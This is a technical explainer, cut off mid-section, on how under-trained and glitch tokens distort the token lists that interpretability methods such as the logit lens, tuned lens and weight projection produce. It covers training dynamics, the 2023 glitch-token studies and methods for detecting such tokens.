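# Under-trained tokens as a source of noise when a language model's internals are read through its vocabulary

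## How a model's internal vectors are read as lists of tokens

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. Common vocabularies hold between about 30,000 and 260,000 tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. Between reading and writing tokens, the model computes with vectors, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that people can't interpret directly. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what such models compute internally, can translate a vector into tokens with little computation. They multiply it with the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and read the ten or twenty tokens with the highest scores. If these include "food", "Food" and "meal", the vector presumably has something to do with food.

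Some tokens in the vocabulary almost never appeared in the model's training text. These under-trained tokens still get scores like all the others, and they can fill the top of the list regardless of what the vector represents.

### How a vocabulary acquires tokens that training hardly touches

Most current models build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a compression technique that Sennrich and colleagues adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). The procedure starts from single characters (in most present-day models, single bytes). It counts all neighbouring pairs in a body of text, replaces the most frequent pair everywhere with a new symbol, and repeats. Each merge adds one entry, so the vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model whose tokenizer many later models reused, has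 50,257 entries: 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the same order it learned them.

Merging two tokens into a longer one does not remove them from the vocabulary. The procedure built " practition" on the way to " practitioner" (the leading space belongs to the token), and " practition" stayed in the vocabulary even though longer tokens then covered nearly every occurrence of it. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* gives counts from OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text: 9,942 for " practitioner", 14,646 for " practitioners" and 13 for " practition", mostly from misspellings and broken lines. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) call such leftovers intermediate merge residues. They classify between 4 and 10 percent of the Latin-alphabet entries in six widely used tokenizers as residues. Their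 test compares how often a piece occurs alone with how often it occurs inside longer tokens, so a residue can still be fairly common in absolute terms, and not every residue is under-trained.

A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's has the same effect. Developers usually train the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller body of text (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*). A string that is frequent in that text gets its own token, but if the model's training text lacks the string, the token goes unused in training. A single prolific source is enough to create a token. *From Where Words Come* (2026) traces two of the first 5,000 merges in a tokenizer for program code, "PHPFHIR" and "chordie", to a single software project each.

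Under-trained tokens seem to be more common when a model and its tokenizer were trained on different data. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on other text, and Land and Bartolo confirmed more under-trained tokens in both than in GPT-2 itself. GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokenizer and model on the same dataset, has very few. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has many. These comparisons all fit the pattern, but the models also differ in other ways, and Land and Bartolo say only that matching data is likely part of the explanation.

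Developers also add some unused entries on purpose, such as control markers reserved for later use. And a vocabulary that includes every possible byte contains thirteen byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text. Only such entries should be called "untrained", because we can be sure that the training text never contained them. "Under-trained" is the safer term for the rest, since outsiders seldom have the training data to check.

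### From a vector to a ranked list

The model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far.

After the last layer two steps remain. The final normalization rescales the vector to a standard size (some versions also subtract the mean, and most multiply each coordinate by a learned gain). Then the model multiplies the result with the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. For a token t with row w_t and a final vector h,

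score(t) = w_t · norm(h)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits of all tokens into probabilities that sum to one, without changing their order.

Take a model so small that its vectors have three numbers and its vocabulary five tokens. All values here are invented. The final vector is h = (7, 5, 1), and this model normalizes by dividing by the root mean square of the entries, √((49 + 25 + 1)/3) = 5, which gives norm(h) = (1.4, 1.0, 0.2). The row of " piano" is (1.5, 0.5, 0), so its score is 1.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0 × 0.2 = 2.6. The same sum for every row gives the ranking:

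| Token | Row | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| " piano" | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.6 | 0.475 |
| " violin" | (1.0, 1.0, −0.5) | 2.3 | 0.352 |
| " the" | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.3 | 0.129 |
| " attRot" | (0, −0.5, 1.0) | −0.3 | 0.026 |
| " river" | (−1.0, 0.5, 1.0) | −0.7 | 0.018 |

The top two tokens are " piano" and " violin", so a reader would guess that the vector relates to musical instruments. The odd string " attRot" is a real entry in GPT-2's vocabulary. The largest GPT-2 uses the same arithmetic, with 1,600 numbers per vector and 50,257 rows.

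### Four ways to apply the same matrix

Nothing in this arithmetic requires h to come from the last layer. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist took vectors from the middle layers of GPT-2, multiplied them with the same matrix, and found that the top tokens often made sense. This is the logit lens. With h_ℓ for the residual stream after layer ℓ,

score(t) = w_t · norm(h_ℓ)

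The method keeps the normalization because the unembedding matrix was trained on normalized vectors, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text breaks off after "an aut", and some layers decode to "oreceptor" before later ones decode to the correct "oregressive".

The lens is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same thing, and the lens would then return meaningless tokens. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer only adds to the stream, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn, and training penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. The post also reports that the lens can fail in the earliest layers, where its output often looks like naive guesses at the next word and just as often like "weird nonsense".

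Weight projection does without any text. It takes a fixed direction v from the model's weights or from a learned feature and computes

score(t) = w_t · v

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such uses. Projecting the output weights of a single neuron may give "press", "news" and "media". The same projection can be applied to the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite internal vectors as sums of a few reusable parts. Researchers can usually skip the division by size here, because the length of v scales all scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. A learned gain does change the ranking, because it weights some coordinates more than others. Zhang and colleagues note that the method's weak point is the assumption that v uses the same coordinates as the output.

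That assumption fails badly in some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for several model families, and that the layout of the vectors drifts from layer to layer. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ:

score(t) = w_t · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

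Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the resulting probabilities match those of the model's final layer as closely as possible. The model itself stays unchanged.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also has a matrix per layer but does not fit it to the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They ask how much a small change in the stream at layer ℓ and position p would shift the final-layer vector at the same position or any later position q, and average the answer over positions and a thousand prompts:

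score(t) = w_t · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ), with J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,q / ∂h_ℓ,p

The aim is to surface words that the model is disposed to produce at some point, and not only the very next one.

Every one of these formulas begins with w_t, the row of the unembedding matrix for token t. The tuned lens and the J-lens change the vector before multiplying it by this matrix, but they don't change the matrix itself. If some of its rows carry no useful information about their tokens, a better A_ℓ or J_ℓ won't fix those rows.

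### The glitch tokens of 2023

Under-trained tokens first drew wide attention for what they did as inputs. In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were studying how GPT models arrange token embeddings, the vectors through which a model reads tokens. They grouped the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each, expecting a typical member. As they reported that February in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, they instead kept finding the same handful of strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which were unrelated to the cluster or to anything else. Many of these tokens lay close to the centroid, the average position of all 50,257 tokens, rather than closest to the origin of the space, as the pair had first suspected.

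They then asked the models about the strings. When told to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT returned "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it returned "182". An instruction-following version of GPT-3 responded to requests to repeat a token with evasions ("I can't hear you") or insults, or spelled out some other word. For " guiActiveUn" it produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, even at a setting that should make the output the same every time.

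To count such tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins prompted a model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. This left a few thousand suspect tokens, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, and 374 remained suspect. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly word fragments, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT returned as "website".

Their follow-up post, *solidgoldmagikarp iii glitch token archaeology*, traces many of the strings to their sources. Several are the names of Reddit users who posted in a forum for counting upwards, one number per post. Others come from the back end of an online shop or from the log files of computer games. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer contained such pages, while the more carefully selected text used to train the model did not. They offered this only as a partial explanation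 and said they had no good argument for why the tokens gather near the centroid.

Later counts support the idea that these tokens are rare in training text more firmly than the idea that they are completely absent. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports no occurrences of " SolidGoldMagikarp" or " TheNitrome" in OpenWebText, but 29 of " petertodd", which also made GPT-3 misbehave. Rare tokens do not always cause visible faults. In GPT-2, "ortunately", with 14 occurrences, caused misbehavior, while " volunte", with 34, did not. It is therefore useful to distinguish under-trained tokens, which are defined by their training history, from glitch tokens, which are under-trained tokens that visibly make a model misbehave.

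OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but in June 2023 the software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-4 read " davidjl", another name from the counting forum, as "jndl" or "JDL". *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models with glitch tokens. In its example, a model takes "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a game about building forts. The paper uses the term more broadly, for any token that a model fails to repeat, to spell or to count the letters of, and 17 percent of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B meets that definition. Because a model can miscount the letters of a token that appeared millions of times in its training data, that percentage is not an estimate of how many tokens are under-trained.

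All of this concerns tokens as inputs to a model, but a token list depends on their rows in the output matrix. In models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, the same matrix is used for input and output. In other models, the input vector of a token that never occurs in the training data stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero. Its output row, however, changes at every training step, because training keeps lowering the score of tokens that are never the correct next token. Land and Bartolo point out that this moves all such rows in a similar direction.

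### What comes back when there is nothing to read

A top-k list, the k highest-scoring tokens for a vector, always has k entries, whether or not the scores mean anything. For example, the vector (−1, −5, 7), drawn at random, becomes (−0.2, −1.0, 1.4) after normalization in the toy model above. The scores are then 1.9 for " attRot", 1.1 for " river", 0.1 for " the", −0.8 for " piano" and −1.9 for " violin", so the top two tokens are " attRot" and " river". Softmax gives " attRot" a probability of 0.59, more than " piano" had in the earlier example, where the vector was meaningful. An example with five made-up rows shows only that this can happen, but that is enough to show that a high probability at the top of the list is not evidence of meaning by itself.

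A projection's noise floor is the output it gives for vectors that carry no relevant information, like the hiss a microphone records in an empty room. The more a real vector's token list stands out from that floor, the stronger it is as evidence. Without checking the floor, a researcher can't tell whether the list reflects information in the vector or just tokens that the matrix tends to return anyway.

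Measurements show that the logit lens can be strongly biased towards certain vocabulary items regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts in GPT-Neo-2.7B and compared them with the averages at the final layer. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the outputs of a small and a very large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. Belrose and colleagues do not report which items the lens is biased towards, so their figure doesn't show how much of the bias is due to under-trained tokens.

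The floor also looks different from lens to lens. In the early layers of the Claude model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens returned plausible next tokens at the same depth, but its advantage there came almost entirely from the constant b_ℓ. Because b_ℓ is the same for every input, the tuned lens's output contained very little information about the vector. Fluent lists therefore need to be compared with a floor as much as garbled ones do.

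Under-trained tokens mislead in both styles. A human reader will probably discount " attRot", but it still takes a place that an informative token could have had. Leftover fragments are harder to spot. For example, " practition" high in a list suggests medicine or law, and a reader, or another language model asked to summarize the list, may well base an explanation on it.

Very frequent words can also crowd a list. If " the" appears near the top for vector after vector, it hides more specific tokens as much as an under-trained token would. But the row for " the" is among the best trained in the matrix, and its high score can be correct because " the" is often a likely next word. The remedy for frequent words is to subtract what the model predicts in general. A high score for an under-trained token usually can't be justified in the same way, because the token is almost never a likely next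 word.

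## Why rarely seen tokens distort the ranking

A model almost never outputs " attRot", because training keeps lowering that token's score. But training lowers the score only for the final-layer vectors that ordinary text produces. Researchers often project other vectors onto the vocabulary, such as a direction from the weights or the residual stream at an early layer, and " attRot" does not necessarily score low for those. Whether it does depends on the token's row in the unembedding matrix after training.

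### How training moves a single row

At each position of the training text the model gives every token t a probability p_t. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually comes next. Let y_t be 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and let h now stand for the final vector after normalization, so that the logit of t is w_t · h. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p_t − y_t, and the derivative of the logit with respect to the row is h. Together they give

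∂loss/∂w_t = (p_t − y_t) h

Training takes a small step against this derivative. With a step size η, called the learning rate, the row changes as follows:

w_t ← w_t + η (y_t − p_t) h

The correct token's row moves towards h, and every other row moves away from h in proportion to the probability the model gave its token. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) credits the formula to Biś and colleagues (2021), who called the joint push away from h the "common enemy effect".

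In the earlier five-token example, h was (1.4, 1.0, 0.2). Suppose the right answer is " piano", which has a probability of 0.475. Its row then moves by 0.525 η h. The rows of " violin", " the", " attRot" and " river" move by −0.352, −0.129, −0.026 and −0.018 times η h. The step for " attRot" is tiny, but it is in the same direction as the steps for the other wrong answers.

For a token that is never the right answer, y_t is 0 every time. After any amount of such training its row is

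w_t = starting row − η × (sum of p_t h over all training positions)

Final vectors have a large component in common, so the sum points mostly along their average, and the rows of all never-right tokens drift in roughly the opposite direction, the shared untrained direction. The match is not exact, because each token's sum gives more weight to the texts where the model assigned that token a higher probability. Land and Bartolo describe the direction as a learned constant that the residual stream shares with certain rows. It lets the model give strongly negative logits to never-right tokens whatever the text is about, and their indicators for finding such tokens build on it.

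The random differences between the starting rows matter less and less as training continues. In a simplified case where h and the scores of all other tokens stay fixed, e^(−s) grows by the same amount at every step for a never-right token with score s. Two such tokens that start with scores of 0 and −1 have scores of −4.62 and −4.63 once e^(−s) has grown by 100 for each. The scores fall more and more slowly because a token with a low probability gets only a weak push. In a real model, h changes from text to text and the rows stay more distinct. Any part of a starting row that is perpendicular to all final vectors doesn't change under this rule.

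How well a token's output row is trained depends on how often the token is the correct prediction, which can differ from how often it occurs. For example, a marker that opens every training text can have a well-trained input row, but if the model never has to predict the marker, its output row will be left untrained, like that of " attRot".

Rare tokens may also affect the rows of common ones. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) identifies one part of the gradient on rare tokens' rows as the key cause of a crowding that affects the whole vocabulary. The same loss could plausibly spread the effect to common tokens, because training also moves the final vector h towards the row of the right answer and away from the probability-weighted average of all rows. If many rows already point away from the average final vector, this pushes the final vectors further in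 the direction opposite to those rows. The effect should be strongest early in training, when the model still gives rare tokens noticeable probabilities.

### What Adam, weight decay and tied embeddings change

Under plain gradient descent, the steps of all rows sum to zero, so individual rows move but their mean doesn't change. This is because the probabilities add up to one and exactly one y_t equals one, which makes the sum of all (y_t − p_t) zero. In the toy example, 0.525 for " piano" balances a total of −0.525 for the other four tokens.

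In trained models the mean row is often far from zero. Gao and colleagues described in 2019 how token rows crowd into a narrow region away from the origin. Biś and colleagues later found that most of this crowding comes from a shift common to all rows, because the rows spread out almost evenly once the mean row is subtracted. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk argue that the push away from h produces this shift only in combination with Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models.

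Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradient (plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero). At the first step, this leaves only the gradient's sign, so in the toy model every coordinate of " piano" moves up by η and every coordinate of the other four rows moves down by η. " attRot" moves as far as " piano", although its gradient is twenty times smaller. The steps no longer cancel, and the mean row moves by −0.6 η in each coordinate. With a vocabulary of 50,257, one row would move up and 50,256 would move down.

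Later steps are less extreme because Adam averages over many texts, but the imbalance remains. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the average squared gradient that Adam keeps for each row and found it roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Adam divides by the square root of this quantity, so a token that is 10,000 times rarer gets steps about 100 times larger for the same gradient. Adam also keeps moving the row of a token that is never the correct next token. Under plain gradient descent, the steps shrink as p_t falls, but Adam divides by a gradient size that shrinks too, so the row keeps moving until its gradient is small compared with ε.

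To test the explanation, they trained pairs of models that differed only in the optimizer for the token matrix. Their variant, Coupled Adam, replaces each row's own average squared gradient with the average over the vocabulary, so all rows get the same effective learning rate and the steps cancel again. For the smallest model, they also tried gradient descent with momentum, where the steps cancel too.

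| Model and training text | Optimizer for the token matrix | Length of the mean row, relative to the average row length | Correlation of row length with token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | Adam | 0.82 | −0.66 |
| same | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| same | gradient descent with momentum | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | Adam | 0.41 | −0.52 |
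| same | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The shift almost disappears when the small model is trained without standard Adam, which is strong evidence for the explanation. It also grows with training. In the small model under Adam, the relative length of the mean row rose from 0.67 after 5 billion tokens to 0.82 after 20 billion. The last column matters more for token lists. Rarer tokens tend to have longer rows under Adam and shorter ones under the other two optimizers. This correlation covers the whole vocabulary, though, and does not isolate the tokens that never occurred.

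Some models also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction λη at each step. Unlike an unused input row, an output row does not simply shrink towards zero, because the push away from h continues. Under plain gradient descent, the row settles where the two effects balance:

w_t = −(average of p_t h) / λ

Weight decay erases the random starting row and leaves only the shared direction. The untrained rows become shorter and more alike, and if p_t is tiny they end up near zero. Under Adam they get that short only if the gradient falls well below ε, because otherwise Adam scales the update back up. Whether a model's untrained rows are long or short therefore depends on training details that developers seldom publish, so it's easier to measure the rows than to predict their length.

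With tied embeddings, the same row also receives gradients as an input, but only when its token occurs in the text. A token that never occurs receives gradients only as an output. If someone later types that token, its input vector reflects only that the token should never come next. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying causes the shift that remains in their larger models even under Coupled Adam, but they did not test this.

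### How the rows affect a top-k list

The ranking works as it should on ordinary final vectors, where tokens that are never the correct next token score far below the rest. Problems arise with other vectors, such as a direction v that has random coordinates and is unrelated to any token. Over many such directions, a token's score w_t · v averages zero and has a spread proportional to the length of its row. The illustrative numbers that follow assume Gaussian scores and a vocabulary of 50,000 well-trained tokens, whose scores have a spread of 1, and 250 under-trained ones.

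Rows that share a direction rise and fall as a block. If u is the shared untrained direction, each under-trained row is a multiple of u plus a remainder r_t of its own, and its score is

score(t) = a (u · v) + r_t · v

The first term is about the same for all 250 under-trained tokens, so it moves them up or down the ranking together. For final vectors from real text, u · v is negative and they move down. For a random direction, it is positive half of the time. Suppose the remainders are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the first term is +2. On average, about 5.7 under-trained tokens then score above 4, compared with 1.6 of the 50,000 others, so under-trained tokens make up nearly four fifths of the tokens above that score. If v is replaced by −v, the first term becomes −2 and almost no under-trained token scores that high. For many directions in a model's weights,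 the choice between v and −v is arbitrary, yet it can determine whether under-trained tokens dominate the top of the list.

Longer rows reach the top of the ranking more often even if they share no direction. If the scores of the 250 under-trained tokens have a spread of 1.5 around zero, on average 0.96 of them score above 4, again against 1.6 of the others. Under-trained tokens are then 0.5 percent of the vocabulary but about 38 percent of the tokens that score above 4, and about two thirds of those above 4.5. These averages do not depend on whether the scores are independent. If the long rows also share a direction, the averages stay the same, but many lists contain no under-trained tokens and a few contain dozens.

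Rows near zero score close to 0 for every vector, which usually puts them in the middle of the ranking. But if the trained rows have a large component in common, their scores can all be negative at once. If those scores average −5 with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 50,000 trained tokens typically scores about −0.9, and all 250 near-zero rows rank above it. The top 250 tokens would then be ones the model has learned almost nothing about, ordered by what little remains of their starting values.

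The common component adds the same amount to every score if all rows share it equally, so it distorts the ranking only when some rows lack it or have more of it than others. The larger the component, the more often a near-zero row would top the list for a random vector. If the rest of each row behaves randomly, this would happen for about one vector in 500 with the proportions of the small Adam-trained model above (0.82), and practically never with those of the larger model (0.41). However, vectors from inside a model are not random and can have a large projection onto the common component.

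### Long and short rows in real models

In GPT-2 small, many of the longest rows belong to rare tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) plots the length of every row and marks the 141 glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins listed for GPT-2. Some of these glitch tokens have rows among the longest, but others have short rows. The plot uses a token's number in the vocabulary as a proxy for its frequency, since byte-pair encoding tends to create frequent tokens first. In a sample of 9 billion tokens from OpenWebText, the rank correlation between number and frequency was −0.725.

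Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how much row length affects a ranking of tokens. An attention head, the component that copies information between text positions, reads and writes through a small subspace of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this subspace has 64 dimensions, compared with 768 for the full stream. They projected all token rows onto these subspaces and ranked the tokens by the length of the projection. Across 144 heads, the rank correlation between this length and the full row length averaged 0.73. After they divided every row by its length, the average was −0.39. Without that division, the ranking therefore depends largely on the token matrix and much less on the head it is meant to describe. Long rows have the same advantage when tokens are ranked by a signed score instead of projected length.

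Their data point to a further problem with weight projection in GPT-2. The model's final normalization ends by adding a fixed vector β, so every logit includes the term w_t · β, which raises or lowers the token's logit by the same amount for every text. In GPT-2 small, this term lowers the logits of the longest rows the most. A logit lens that applies the full normalization keeps the term, but a weight projection drops it and so removes the reduction from the rows most likely to score high by chance. GPT-J and Phi-2 have a separate constant for each token in their last layer, and a projection that omits it could have a similar effect.

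The common component is more extreme in the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, whose token rows have an average length of 11.4 and a mean vector of length 11. Any two rows therefore point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.93 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). Subtracting the mean lowers that average to 0.002. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times this cosine, so when the cosine is nearly constant, length decides the ranking. When a token's input vector is scored directly with the output matrix, the top result in GPT-2 is almost always the token itself, while in GPT-Neo it is always the token with the longest row, whatever the input.

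By the same rough calculation, a near-zero row in a matrix with GPT-Neo's proportions would top the list for about one random vector in eight. These averages can't show whether GPT-Neo contains such rows.

### The dispute over the centroid

Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens at the centre of many clusters, which seemed to suggest a different geometry. One commenter on their post attributed the clusters to tied embeddings, arguing that the training signal for such tokens comes entirely from the output side, so the clusters in GPT-2 would reflect output behaviour. The commenter doubted that GPT-3 would show the same pattern, because they believed it has separate input and output matrices.

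In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, published soon afterwards, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) measured how far each token's row lies from the centroid, and the distances complicate both accounts.

| Model | Embeddings | Nearest token | Average distance | Farthest token | Glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | tied | 1.53 (" externalToEVA") | 3.39 | 5.57 ("SPONSORED") | mostly among the nearest |
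| GPT-2 XL | tied | 1.10 ("'re") | 1.84 | 3.34 ("rawdownload") | among the farthest |
| GPT-J | separate | 0.06 (" attRot") | 1.00 | 1.31 (an incomplete character) | among the nearest |

Tying cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL both have tied embeddings, but glitch tokens lie near the centroid in GPT-2 small and far from it in GPT-2 XL. GPT-J has separate matrices, and its glitch tokens also lie near the centroid. Still, GPT-J fits the reply's main point, that the input and output rows of such tokens have different histories. The distances reported for GPT-J are those of input rows, and rows that started small and never received a gradient would be expected to lie almost exactly at the centre, as these do. This does not show that GPT-J's output rows are also short. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the rows may have stayed near their starting values, and that different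 starting values could explain the differences between models.

In both GPT-2 models, the glitch tokens' distances from the centroid fall in a narrow band. The 21 nearest tokens in GPT-2 small lie between 1.530 and 1.537 from it, and the 20 farthest in GPT-2 XL lie between 3.321 and 3.340. Such similar distances don't prove that the tokens' rows lie close together, but a single tight cluster to one side of the centroid would produce them. A shared push during training would create such a cluster.

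The list for GPT-2 small also helps reconcile the centroid finding with the long rows. Several glitch tokens are among the farthest from the centroid, including "soDeliveryDate" at 5.41, "inventoryQuantity" at 5.23 and "natureconservancy" at 5.12. So the model has at least two groups of glitch tokens, one near the centroid and one far from it. Perhaps the near group almost never occurred in training, while the far group occurred on a few very particular pages, but nobody seems to have checked this against the training text.

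The near group turned up in the middle of so many clusters because tokens close to the centroid are also relatively close to unrelated tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that glitch tokens appeared among the closest neighbours of almost any token they tried, and a commenter identified this as hubness, a known effect in spaces with many dimensions. In such a space, the directions from the centroid to two unrelated tokens are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between the tokens is about the sum of their squared distances from the centroid. In GPT-2 small, a typical token is 3.39 from the centroid and " externalToEVA" is 1.53. Two unrelated typical tokens are therefore about √(3.39² + 3.39²) = 4.8 apart, but a typical token is only about √(3.39² + 1.53²) = 3.7 from " externalToEVA", even when the two are unrelated.

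Hubness is about distance, though, while a token list ranks tokens by dot product. A row near the centroid is close to all the others, but that closeness gives it no advantage in a dot product, whereas a long row far from the centroid does have an advantage. The tokens at the centre of the 2023 clusters are therefore not necessarily the ones that fill the lists from a logit lens or a weight projection.

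Rumbelow and Watkins also tested whether a token's position affects behaviour. They gave each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, and then one of 85 glitch tokens to repeat. GPT-2 XL repeated 51 percent of them, GPT-2 small 21 percent and GPT-J 20 percent, whereas all three repeated at least 82 percent of ordinary words. They proposed that closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat. The results fit this explanation, but three models are too few to confirm it, especially as they also differ in size and training.

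### The opposite pull of frequent tokens

The final vectors share a common component, and the rows of tokens that are never the right answer drift away from it. This component has a counterpart that involves frequent tokens. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates of the last layer that have extreme values for most texts. They ran eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 text fragments and called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median value ranked among the top 1 percent of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand coordinates.

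When Macocco and colleagues set 36 outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B to zero, the share of next words the model predicted correctly fell from 43.0 to 34.3 percent, and the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. Setting 36 random dimensions to zero changed almost nothing. When they kept only the 36 outlier dimensions and set the other 5,084 to zero, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and " the" made up 15,272 of its 50,000 predictions.

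In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions act like a constant bonus for frequent tokens. Even in texts where Pythia-12B correctly predicted " States", they added about 5 to the logit of " the". " States" ranked higher only because the remaining coordinates gave it a larger advantage. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions contributed almost nothing to the logits of frequent tokens, and in StableLM-12B they favoured no particular token.

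The gradient formula links this bonus to the under-trained tokens. If a coordinate of h is large and positive in nearly every text, each training step lowers that coordinate in the row of a token that is never the correct next token, while many steps raise it in the row of " the". Adam strengthens the effect because it takes larger steps in coordinates where the gradient keeps the same sign. The same few coordinates should therefore raise the scores of frequent tokens and lower those of under-trained ones. Macocco and colleagues found that token frequency correlates more strongly with the rows' values in outlier dimensions than in most others, but they did not examine under-trained tokens separately, so the effect on those tokens remains an inference.

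If this explanation is right, the layer a vector comes from matters. Most of the last layer's outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so a vector from the middle of the model may lack the values that lower the scores of under-trained tokens. The logit lens would then rank those tokens against the rest of the vocabulary without that penalty. When a vector has the full values, common tokens such as " the" and " a" can rank high in its list whatever else it represents.

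## Finding the under-trained tokens in a model

Models that share a tokenizer don't always have the same under-trained tokens, so each model needs its own list. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, even though all three use GPT-2's tokenizer. Their search checks the tokenizer, measures the token matrices, and then asks the model to repeat each suspect token. They designed it to find tokens that disrupt a model when someone types them. A researcher who wants to clean up a token list can reuse most of the search, but has to measure different rows and keep some tokens that the original search sets aside.

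### Checks that need only the tokenizer

The basic check decodes each vocabulary entry to text, encodes that text again, and compares the result with the original entry. If the two differ, Land and Bartolo call the entry unreachable, because ordinary text never produces it. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) first puts the character "«" in front of every string to keep the encoding consistent.

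Unreachable entries mostly come from configuration errors or from conflicts between learned and hand-added tokens. StableLM2's tokenizer, for example, splits all numbers into single digits, so it never produces the multi-digit tokens it inherited from OpenAI's tokenizer. Command R has more than 1,400 hand-added emoji entries that are unreachable and, judging by their rows, clearly untrained.

The round trip does not work for entries that contain only part of a character. UTF-8 uses up to four bytes per character, and byte-pair encoding can merge some of these bytes into a token without the rest. Many such tokens occur in normal text, so they need a separate list and a check of their rows. Single bytes also belong on that list. Thirteen byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, and some others are always covered by longer tokens. Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral also have byte entries for ordinary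 characters that already have their own token, and the tokenizer never uses these duplicates.

Control markers and reserved entries are easy to find because their names are usually in angle or square brackets. The matrix can also have more rows than the tokenizer has entries. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257 entries, but its matrix has 50,400 rows, so 143 rows are padding.

Some of the tokens these checks flag turn out to be well trained. Land and Bartolo expected the marker for masked-out words to be untrained, but in many models it had evidently occurred in training. They think this is probably because program code and tutorials about language models contain the marker as plain text. In OLMo they found over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, many of which appear in the training counts. They traced this partly to a change in the tokenizer software, so an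 entry that is unreachable today may have been reachable when the developers prepared the training text.

### Counting the leftovers of merges

Merge leftovers such as " practition" pass the round-trip test because misspelled or broken text can still produce them. Searching for long entries contained in even longer ones is a quick way to find candidates, but telling which are rare requires counting tokens in a body of text.

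Sun and colleagues compute the following ratio for each token:

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

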